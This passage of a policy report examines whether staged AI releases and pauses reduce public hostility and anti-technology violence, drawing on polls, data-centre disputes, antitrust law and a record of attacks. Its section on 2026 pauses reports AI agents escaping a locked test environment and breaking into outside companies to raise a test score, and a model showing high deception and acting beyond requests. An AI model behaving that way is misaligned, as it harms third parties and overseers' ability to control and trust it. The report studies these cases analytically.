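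The institute favours stricter regulation of AI, so it would hope for this result. "Safety guardrails" is also an agreeable phrase that would probably raise support for most things, and some respondents may have taken it to cover the building as well as the models. The institute also reports that 72 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans would accept a data centre with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question that produced 47 per cent overall. They fit a separate question, in which voters preferred a data centre under guardrails to one under no rules by 74 to 6. Still, 19 points is a large effect, and the poll is in line with the Australian mining experiment, in which governance mattered more than benefits.

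Other conditions also help in surveys. In Embold's May poll, 73 per cent expected a nearby data centre to raise electricity prices, but only 46 per cent did when it generated part of its power on site from renewable sources. The word "renewable" made Democrats and independents more favourable and Republicans less so. *People against data centers are really opposed to a 'bad bargain'* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that three-quarters of respondents in another survey would be more supportive if developers offset residents' costs. Such questions encourage people to say yes, and someone who becomes "more supportive" may still be opposed, which may be why these surveys have been much more encouraging than polls of actual opposition.

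### Low trust, or late and unenforceable offers

The offers may have failed because residents distrust the companies and treat any offer as further evidence against them. Another plausible explanation is that the offers could have worked, but they came after people had made up their minds, and nobody could enforce them. A developer who believes the second explanation would sign a binding contract before choosing a site, while one who believes the first would expect even that to fail.

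The Rainey Center's figures and the AI Policy Institute's poll favour the second account, while the refusals in Heatmap's poll and the reaction in Hazle Township favour the first. Loudoun County is harder for the second account to explain, because residents there already receive benefits. Taxes on data centres have nearly doubled school spending while homeowners' tax rates have fallen, The Next Web reports. Yet 51 per cent of Loudoun residents think data centres make their tax bills worse, according to The Spokesman-Review, so many of them have evidently not noticed the gains.

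Zhang and Siddiki report in *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that years of living beside data centres have not made northern Virginians welcome more of them. Across the state, opposition to building them rose from under 25 per cent to almost 60 per cent in three years, according to a Washington Post survey cited in *A Way Forward on Data Centers*, a paper by the Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group. These findings give little support to the view that familiarity brings acceptance, although the number and size of the buildings grew over that time. Loudoun's residents also had no say over many of the data centres until 2025, so their case cannot show how the same taxes would have affected goodwill if residents had first had a fair hearing.

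Virginia is making companies contribute by taxing the electricity that data centres use at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, up to about $600 million a year. A compulsory tax is harder to call a bribe than a voluntary offer, and companies cannot withdraw it. But the money goes to the state, and residents who live close enough to hear the fans may notice the benefit as little as Loudoun's homeowners notice their lower property tax rates.

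Some towns negotiate a community benefits agreement, a contract in which the developer promises specific payments or limits in return for local support. A court can enforce such a contract but not a national pledge. There is no good evidence yet that signing one early lowers hostility.

### Moratoria and bans

Many places have stopped construction instead of bargaining. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a one-year moratorium, and Texas has paused permits for large data centres. Voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent ban in June 2026, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium.

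Data Center Watch, a tracking project run by an AI firm, counts nearly 400 local groups opposing data centres, including 57 in Virginia. That is twice as many groups as a year earlier. The UVA institute valued blocked or stalled projects at more than $100 billion in October but $68 billion in November, probably because the definitions differed.

Local politicians now take a risk by approving a data centre. Half the city council of Festus, Missouri, lost re-election after approving one, according to the Bull Moose Project, and elsewhere opponents have threatened officials. These risks make early negotiation less likely, because councillors who expect to lose office for talking to a developer have good reason to refuse.

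The moratoria are a reaction to hostility, so comparing places with and without them runs into reverse causation. New York's halt expires after a year unless the state renews it. A company could use that year to negotiate a binding agreement with a town before building resumes, whereas in Monterey Park it would first have to persuade voters to repeal the ban.

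## Staged release of AI models and public opinion

Voters in Monterey Park could ban data centres, but the public does not vote on AI models. A few companies decide when to release a model, and people in most of the world can then use it almost at once. Several of these companies say they release AI gradually. Sometimes they mean holding a model back and releasing it in steps, but more often they mean releasing a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last.

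### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's language model GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts. In February 2019, the company released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Between releases, OpenAI and outside partners looked for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, reports minimal evidence of misuse, which was one reason the company published the two largest versions.

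OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was staged deployment in the strict sense, because the company could have stopped at any size if it had found serious harm. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the staging was also meant to give society time to get used to such models. The extra time probably had little effect, because GPT-2 was a file for programmers to download and most of the public never came across it.

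OpenAI did not fully control the schedule either. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized model, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released the original. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its servers first and planned to publish the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model, later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

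### Small steps and short gaps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Holding the model back made sense if powerful AI was going to arrive in a single jump, but OpenAI now expects continuous progress and thinks the way to make the next model safe is to learn from how people use the current one. It calls this iterative deployment, and hopes to learn about misuse, give society time to adapt and let people benefit from AI. Of these aims, only giving society time to adapt concerns public acceptance, and OpenAI does not explain how it would know that society had adapted.

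*OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that a company that really wanted gradual release would publish one model, wait until society had fully adapted, and only then publish the next. OpenAI could reply that if research continues during the wait, the next model will be a bigger shock. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by METR, an AI evaluation institute, that the length of software task AI can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the length increases by about 19 per cent between monthly releases (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19) and eightfold between yearly ones.

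Frequent releases make each step smaller but don't change the overall pace. A clerk who needs two years to change occupation gets no more time from 24 small releases than from two large ones, although she does get an earlier warning. A fixed delay doesn't slow the pace either. If a company always waits six months before releasing a finished model, every release comes six months later and the gaps between releases stay the same. People get more time between one level of capability and the next only if research slows or the delay keeps growing.

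In practice, the gaps between releases have been short. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, later that month. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company was also preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for October.

Companies also stage releases by user. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both given some models to selected partners first. Partners can find faults before the public encounters them, but their use of a model does little to familiarize anyone else with it. The company also usually chooses who gets early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes that a neutral board choose instead, partly because auditors might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

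### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and had kept its largest planned training run on hold. It cited the break-ins and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. Four days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

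Astra came out within weeks. OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking back. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November.

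OpenAI gave only safety reasons for these decisions. A safety pause ends when tests show a model is fit to release, whereas a pause meant to ease public acceptance would have to last until people were ready for it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, came closest to the second idea when he told a podcast that OpenAI might have to pace development to allow time "for society to harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He seems to have meant preparing defences, not winning people over.

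Safety pauses could still affect public hostility to AI. Three Mile Island turned many Americans against nuclear power, so a pause that prevents an accident may also prevent a backlash. But a company that explains why it is pausing also tells the public that its models lie and break into other companies' systems. No pollster seems to have asked whether people thought better of OpenAI for pausing.

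### What the polls recorded

The clearest before-and-after evidence on opinion comes from two Swiss surveys reported in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*. Each questioned about 1,500 people, the first in early 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, and the second in mid-2023, after it. Respondents judged how acceptable it is for AI to make seven kinds of decision, such as setting an insurance premium, diagnosing a patient or releasing a prisoner. The table shows their answers averaged over all seven.

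| Answer (%) | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9 | 30.1 |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4 | 22.0 |
| Neutral | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| Rather acceptable | 22.7 | 21.1 |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| Don't know | 1.9 | 0.7 |

The share of people with the strongest objection rose by six points. The share who objected at all rose by just under five, from 47.3 to 52.1 per cent, so some of the change may come from people whose existing doubts hardened. The share who wanted only humans to make such decisions rose from 18.0 to 25.5 per cent. University graduates' views hardly changed, while people with less education became more critical. That would fit the rival claim if graduates used ChatGPT most, but education may affect both ChatGPT use and opinion.

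By the second survey, 96 per cent of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45 per cent had tried it. The questions were about software in settings such as hospitals and prisons, not chatbots. If ChatGPT caused the fall in acceptance, its release made people warier of software that its makers had nothing to do with.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, and the Alan Turing Institute have surveyed the public in the UK twice. Their report *How do people feel about AI?* (2023) covers the first survey, of more than 4,000 adults in November 2022. NatCen, a research organisation, ran the second two years later. Say (2025) reports in *Survey shows concerns in public attitudes towards AI* that 72 per cent of 3,513 people in the second survey thought laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the first. The first survey left out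 Northern Ireland, but Northern Ireland has under 3 per cent of the UK's population, so including it can explain only about one point of the ten-point rise.

A later Ada Lovelace Institute poll found 89 per cent support for independent regulation, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*. Imogen Parker of the institute argues that making AI "safe before sale" is essential to public confidence and therefore to deployment. But people can want rules without being hostile to AI, and they may misjudge what would reassure them. Europe's rules on GM food, for example, did little to calm the public.

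AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 American adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September, in which 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 per cent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Among Democrats, 76 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. In an earlier American poll of registered voters, described in The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?*, 60 per cent thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6 per cent too slowly.

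AP-NORC conducted its entire poll during OpenAI's second pause, and two-thirds of respondents still thought AI was moving too fast. Many of them had probably not heard of the pause, and other companies did not pause, so the poll is weak evidence of how a longer or wider halt would affect public opinion.

Ipsos's survey of 32 countries, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Differences in release dates are unlikely to explain this, since the main American chatbots reached most countries that allow them within months of one another.

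### No slower release to compare

These surveys cannot show what a slower release would have done, because no similar country received ChatGPT in stages. The Swiss might have become just as wary of a chatbot released gradually over three years, or warier still if critics had spent those years warning about it. AI also became far more capable during this period, and its share of Swiss news coverage roughly tripled.

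Comparing opinion before and after a pause would also be misleading, because OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. Hostility caused by the break-ins would appear just as the company slowed down, so it could be mistaken for a reaction to the pause. Comparisons between countries are subject to reverse causation, because anxious consumers can slow the spread of AI, as Brookings' *Putting on the brakes* argued well before ChatGPT.

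People who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast may be worried about a lack of control or protection rather than speed. The Irish Times column compares them to passengers in a speeding car with neither a seat belt nor their hands on the wheel. In the AP-NORC poll, eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect American workers. People with those worries might accept quite fast change under strict rules, and slower deployment without such rules might not reassure them.

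### Rivals, copies and investors

An AI company that slows down alone to win goodwill loses ground to its rivals, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. Felstead quotes Anthropic's view that a lone pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technology, asked all AI companies to pause some training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused.

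OpenAI has since shown that one company can pause briefly, though it stopped only some of its training. On METR's trend, if a company stopped all work for two weeks, a rival that kept going would gain about 8 per cent in the length of task its models can do. Over six months, that length would almost triple. A company can therefore pause for two weeks without falling far behind, but two weeks is far too short for workers to retrain or legislators to pass a law.

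Investors may shorten pauses further. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in August 2026, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure would partly decide how long safety efforts lasted. Safeguards are also expensive, and OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. But companies also face some commercial pressure to slow down. Freedman thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

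Staged release is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall one or limit who uses it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes how AI companies split over these models in July. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory safety tests. He also wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), because both help China build powerful open-weight models. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that giving everyone access protects against a few companies and governments controlling the future. His argument is also relevant to backlash, since people may resent a technology more if only selected partners can use it.

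A careful company also gets blamed for what careless ones do. The respondents who thought AI was developing too fast were judging the whole industry, and a break-in by one company's model can make people afraid of every company's models. So even a developer able to go slowly for years might gain little goodwill by doing so.

### When slowing together is illegal

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

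Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in California. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that this exchange was an agreement among competitors to slow down, which would make the plaintiffs' subscriptions worth less. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. To win, they will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that their leaders said similar things.

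A formal pact would be riskier. Felstead explains that American courts condemn some agreements outright, without weighing their benefits, and that an agreement among competitors to limit output is the standard example. A pause would need firm commitments, checks that everyone had stopped and penalties for cheating, all of which would help prove that an agreement existed. Safety may be no defence, since the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, when an engineers' association claimed that price competition would endanger the public.

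Felstead's cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold, because companies obeying it would not be engaged in an antitrust conspiracy. He also thinks it is the least likely solution in the near term. President Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI, and Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would let the companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman saw no need to wait for one.

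A company acting alone can lawfully choose its release dates, test a model for longer, give some users access before others and publish its timetable. It cannot control what its customers buy elsewhere or how fast employers replace staff with AI. Slowing either would take a law, such as the tax on automation that Lehr and Restrepo propose.

### Asking the public

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for public consultation on major decisions. In 2023 the company gave ten teams 100,000 dollars each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. One team asked a representative sample of 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when it gives advice on divisive subjects such as abortion. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports that 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and the same share thought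 the result fair, even if others had not favoured their view.

This measures procedural fairness, which is associated with acceptance in the mining studies. But it covers only people who had just taken part, with no comparison group. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their answers with its published rules. It reported broad agreement and changed some rules where people disagreed.

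In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on principles drawn from public input. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles used to train the model. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities.

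Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. The two did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people who talked to both found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

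Nobody appears to have measured whether any of this made people less hostile to AI. It probably had no effect on the wider public, most of whom never heard of it. The participants had less power over AI than the Cambridge residents' board had over recombinant DNA research. They could influence how a model answers questions, but not whether or when the company releases it.

### A test

Companies often release AI models at different times in different places, but seldom at random. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the United States and Britain in March 2023 and in the European Union that July, after privacy regulators had raised objections. Comparing European and American opinion would therefore not separate the effect of the delay from the effect of whatever had made European regulators wary.

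A better study would start with a new product that people would notice, such as an AI agent that does office work. Its developer would randomly assign America's roughly 210 television markets to three groups. The first would get the full product immediately. The second would get it in steps over two years, with each step depending on published results from the previous one. The third would get the full product all at once after two years.

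The second and third groups would reach full release on the same day, so comparing them would separate the effect of the steps from the effect of waiting. Researchers would survey all three groups before the launch, every six months during it, and for at least three years after the last release. If hostility peaked lower in the second group than in the other two, the steps would have reduced it. If it peaked as high as in the first group but about two years later, they would only have delayed it. Under the rival claim, hostility would rise in the third group while it waits and fall once people have the product.

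To detect a difference of five points, which is about the size of the Swiss change, each group would need roughly 1,570 respondents if their answers were independent:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² = 2 × 0.25 × 7.84 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

Here p is the share opposed, set at one half because that gives the largest sample size, and d is the difference to detect. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. People in the same market watch the same local news, so their answers are not fully independent. Assuming a correlation of 0.02 between their answers and 50 interviews per market, this multiplies the number of people needed by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Each group then needs about 3,100 people in 63 markets. Three groups would need 189 of the 210 markets and about 9,500 interviews a round, more than four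 times as many as the AP-NORC poll.

National news would reach all three groups, so the study would mainly measure the effect of local access to the product. It would record attitudes, and perhaps local protests, but not new federal laws. People in the waiting markets could buy a rival's agent, which would weaken the comparison unless several companies took part. But an agreement among competitors to withhold products from part of the country would raise the same antitrust problem as a joint pause, so Congress would probably have to authorise a full version of the experiment.

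## Violence and extremism

A study of television markets could measure attitudes and perhaps protests, but not violence, because almost nobody commits any. AP-NORC's poll implies that about 170 million American adults think AI is developing too fast. If ten of them, or one in 17 million, had attacked someone over it, a survey of 9,500 people would almost certainly miss them all. In *Beyond Misuse*, Yannick Veilleux-Lepage (2026) counts less than a handful of alleged attackers with a grievance about AI. A policy that made millions of people less worried might have no effect on the few who would do harm, so its effect on violence has to be tested separately.

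### What anti-technology extremists believe

Anti-technology extremism is the belief that modern technology is so grave a threat to people or nature that violence against it is justified. Lubrano (2025), in *Stop the Machines*, a summary of his book on the subject, finds it in three political currents that otherwise have little in common:

- **Insurrectionary anarchists** think an elite is using technology to build a "prison-society". They usually attack property and avoid killing.
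- **Eco-extremists** side with nature against civilisation and advocate indiscriminate violence.
- **Eco-fascists** believe that technology separates a race from its land. They share the wider far right's readiness for mass murder.

All three see technology as a single machine of interdependent parts and expect a catastrophe. They work alone or in small, leaderless cells. Many admire Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995.

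Anti-technology extremism differs from labour protest mainly in what would end it. The dockworkers who struck over automation settled for higher pay and limits on machinery. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, were defending their livelihoods. The extremists Lubrano describes have given up on regulating or reforming technology, so neither a slower schedule nor a share of the profits would satisfy them.

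Some attackers belong to none of these currents. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, attributes two American attacks from April 2026 to such people. Slower, staged deployment seems more likely to influence people like these than to influence committed extremists.

### The record since late 2025

Most of the entries below come from Lubrano. The last two come from Wilkins's *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (2026) and AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

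| Date | Target or event | Motive given or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI campus in Meudon, France | Mass surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| Jan 2026 | Attack on Berlin's power supply, which cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses | Fossil fuels and the energy use of AI data centres |
| 3 Apr 2026 | Arrest of a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism | Opposition to modern technological society |
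| 6 Apr 2026 | Shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor | A planned data centre |
| 6–7 Apr 2026 | Arson at a university building site in Pisa and sabotage of electrical sites near Bourges, France | Links between technology, research and war |
| 10 Apr 2026 | Firebombing of Sam Altman's home and a threat to OpenAI's headquarters | The risk that AI will destroy humanity |
| Sept 2026 | Ransacking of an AI laboratory | Graffiti urged people to burn data centres |
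| Nov 2026 | Threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Apparently a joke by a frustrated user |

The number of attacks on AI depends heavily on how they are defined. Anarchist groups claimed the attacks in Meudon, Berlin, Pisa and Bourges, and each group had other grievances too. The Vulkangruppe, which carried out the Berlin attack, has attacked infrastructure at least 13 times since 2011, well before AI chatbots were widely used. A count of every burned data centre would include one in Kathmandu that, according to The Soufan Center (2025), demonstrators set on fire during protests. It was not an AI site, and the protests were about corruption, inequality and unemployment.

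Prosecutors have described the Altman case in the most detail. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026) alleges that a 20-year-old travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors and asked others to join him. No one was hurt. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm. California has charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. He had written about "our impending extinction", according to the complaint cited in OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

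He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May (Associated Press, 2026), and his preliminary hearing was scheduled for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The same report says his lawyer attributes his actions to acute psychosis. She also told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the dangers of AI (Newsday, 2026). It isn't certain that he acted alone. In June police were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

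In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds into Gibson's house after midnight and left a note reading "No Data Centers" under the doormat. Gibson had supported a data centre in his district. No court had yet established the allegations in either American case when Veilleux-Lepage wrote about them.

Most opposition to AI remains peaceful. Lubrano (2026) argues in *A Silent Escalation* that much of the resistance to data centres stems from their social and environmental effects, not from extremism. Many groups critical of AI distanced themselves from the April attack on Altman's home, according to The Soufan Center (2026).

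### Would fewer losses mean fewer attackers?

Slower deployment could reduce violence most simply by leaving fewer people with a grievance. Veilleux-Lepage argues that AI spreads faster than retraining, labour law and courts can adapt, which he calls the "tempo problem". Some people who are harmed then find no lawful remedy, and a few of them may turn to violence. His article is theoretical and doesn't test this.

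Research on other kinds of political violence gives only weak support to the idea that poverty leads people to take part. Alan Krueger and Jitka Maleckova (2003) compared 129 dead fighters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, with the population they came from. About 28 per cent of the fighters had been poor, compared with 33 per cent of the population, and the fighters were more likely to have reached secondary school. But armed groups may pick capable recruits from a larger pool of angry people, so the comparison does not show that poverty is irrelevant to who volunteers.

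James Piazza (2017) found no link between economic hardship, including the loss of manufacturing jobs, and right-wing terrorism in the 50 American states from 1970 to 2011. But job losses to Chinese imports did shift American elections, so such losses could change votes without producing more attacks.

The man accused of attacking Altman's home does not appear to be a displaced worker either. According to Courthouse News, his lawyer said he had attended community college, worked at a pizzeria and begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. His writings concerned human extinction. The rioters of 1830 had lost their winter work, but they rose in large numbers in their own villages, unlike this handful of isolated attackers.

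People may also turn to violence over losses they only expect. The Soufan Center found that online discussions about data centres often included calls to destroy the centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods. It suggests that the perceived effect of AI on jobs may matter more than the actual effect. If so, protecting workers would reduce the risk of violence only where people noticed the protection and believed it would last.

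### Lawful ways to object

Slower deployment also gives people time to object through hearings, lawsuits and elections. Researchers have studied whether such channels make political violence less likely. Quan Li (2005) examined about 119 countries between 1975 and 1997 and found fewer international terrorist incidents where more people took part in democratic politics, but more where institutions limited the government more tightly. One reading is that participation helps most when the government can act on what people ask for. The countries also differ in other ways that might explain these results, and the study covers only attacks that cross borders, not local ones such as a man shooting at a councillor's house.

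Laura Dugan and Erica Chenoweth (2012) used news reports to classify Israel's actions towards Palestinians from 1987 to 2004 as conciliatory or repressive, then compared them month by month with Palestinian attacks. Attacks generally fell after conciliatory actions and stayed the same or rose after repressive ones, though the pattern varied between phases of the conflict. Governments may conciliate when they already expect calm, which would make conciliation look more effective than it is.

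Their explanation is that concessions can make peaceful behaviour more rewarding for the wider population from which militants draw support. Applied to AI, this favours measures aimed at everyone who is worried, rather than at the people making threats. Lubrano similarly advises governments and companies to engage with lawful critics, because he thinks that repressing or ignoring them could push some towards extremism.

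Data centres provide a partial test of whether lawful opposition prevents violence, because Americans have many legal ways to stop them. Residents have blocked projects and voted out councillors, yet someone still shot at Gibson's house. One shooting cannot show that these channels fail to reduce violence, since there might have been more without them. In France, lawful channels did not protect GM crops from activists, even where scientists had involved opponents in planning the trial.

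The public has far less influence over AI models. Veilleux-Lepage cites the journalist Brian Merchant's account of AI companies lobbying against state regulation, and argues that people who see their votes overridden in this way have reason to think lawful channels are closed. A slower release would change little for them unless the extra time led to a decision they could influence.

Lawful protest groups can also help prevent violence directly. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a threat connected to a man formerly associated with the protest group Stop AI, WIRED reported. The group said that he had renounced non-violence and that it had alerted the police. A government that treated every such group as a security threat might lose warnings like this.

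### The sense of emergency

Someone who believes disaster is close may think there is no time for lawful politics. Lubrano identifies this apocalyptic outlook as one of the beliefs that anti-technology extremists use to justify violence. Slower progress might weaken this outlook by making disaster seem further away.

However, it matters whether companies slow the release of a technology or its development. According to Veilleux-Lepage, the man accused of attacking Altman's home had warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Releasing a finished model in stages does not address that fear, because the company has already built it. A halt to development that outsiders could verify would address it directly, but companies find this kind of slowing the hardest to do alone.

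What companies say about the future may matter as well. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the view that calling AI inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Laurin's experiments found nearly the opposite, that people liked a restriction more once they thought it was certain. Both could be right, because her result is an average over a few hundred people, and a message that reconciles almost everyone to a change may still make a very small number desperate. Surveys will usually miss such a small group.

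A safety pause could also frighten that small number of people more. If Gardels is right about conceding danger, the effect would be strongest on those who already expect extinction, but nobody appears to have measured how they react to a pause.

### Rewarding threats

A visible pause could encourage violence if people think that threats caused it. Jakana Thomas (2014) studied African civil wars from 1989 to 2010 and found that rebel groups that carried out more terrorist attacks were more likely to be granted negotiations and won more concessions. Max Abrahms (2006), by contrast, examined 28 groups that the United States listed as terrorist organisations and judged that they had achieved only three of their 42 policy goals (7 per cent). Thomas studied armed movements that could threaten a government, whereas Abrahms included groups whose demands no government was likely to meet. People who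 attack AI companies have more in common with the weaker groups on Abrahms's list, so they have little reason to expect success, though they may still expect it.

A dispute over animal research in Britain shows how a retreat can move a campaign elsewhere. In January 2004 Cambridge University dropped plans for a primate research centre, citing rising costs, including security. This did not satisfy the campaigners, who turned to a new animal laboratory at Oxford. That July its builder withdrew after shareholders in the parent company received threats. Oxford resumed work in late 2005, protected by a court injunction, and opened the laboratory in 2008. Most of the campaigners were peaceful, and Cambridge's reasons were partly financial.

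Concessions can also split a movement and leave its most violent members in control, as Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argued in 2005 using a formal model. Four months after the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, a republican splinter group killed 29 people with a bomb in Omagh. But far fewer people were killed in the following years than during the conflict, so a study that ended in August 1998 would have made the agreement look like a failure.

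An AI company can reduce the risk of appearing to reward threats by publishing in advance the test results that would make it pause or resume. OpenAI's first pause of 2026 came four months after the attack on Altman's home, and the company gave only safety reasons for the pause. Published criteria would let outsiders check such an explanation. An attacker could still claim credit, but the claim would be less convincing.

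Slower, staged deployment would not affect people who reject technology at any speed. The Vulkangruppe attacked rail networks and power lines years before AI companies had any deployments to pause. Lubrano recommends protecting likely targets and investigating threats, which are the more obvious responses to such groups.

### How many attacks a study would need

No published study appears to have measured whether the pace of a technology's deployment affects extremism. According to Lubrano, there is also no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, because existing databases often classify these attacks as anarchist, environmentalist or right-wing.

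Even a perfect database would contain too few attacks for a reliable comparison. Suppose, hypothetically, that fast deployment led to an average of four attacks a year and slow deployment to two. If attacks occurred independently of one another, a slow year would still have at least as many as a fast year about 27 per cent of the time. The number of years, T, that researchers would need to observe under each policy is approximately:

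T = (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ [2 × (√4 − √2)²] = 7.84 ÷ 0.686 ≈ 11.4

The first bracket sets the same error rates as in the proposed study of television markets. The formula uses square roots because the square root of a count varies by about the same amount whatever the count's average. By this formula, researchers would need more than eleven years of each policy to detect even a halving of attacks. Copycat attacks would lengthen that period because they come in clusters, so each one adds less information.

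Threats are much more common than attacks, so they would give researchers more cases to count. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative already tracks threats against local officials in the United States. Researchers could compare threats before and after a county paused data centre construction with threats over the same period in similar counties that did not. They would again have to allow for reverse causation, where a council imposed a pause because of threats. They would also have to decide what counts as a threat. South Korean police raided a man's home over the threat to Anthropic's headquarters, which he had apparently made to a chatbot as a joke.
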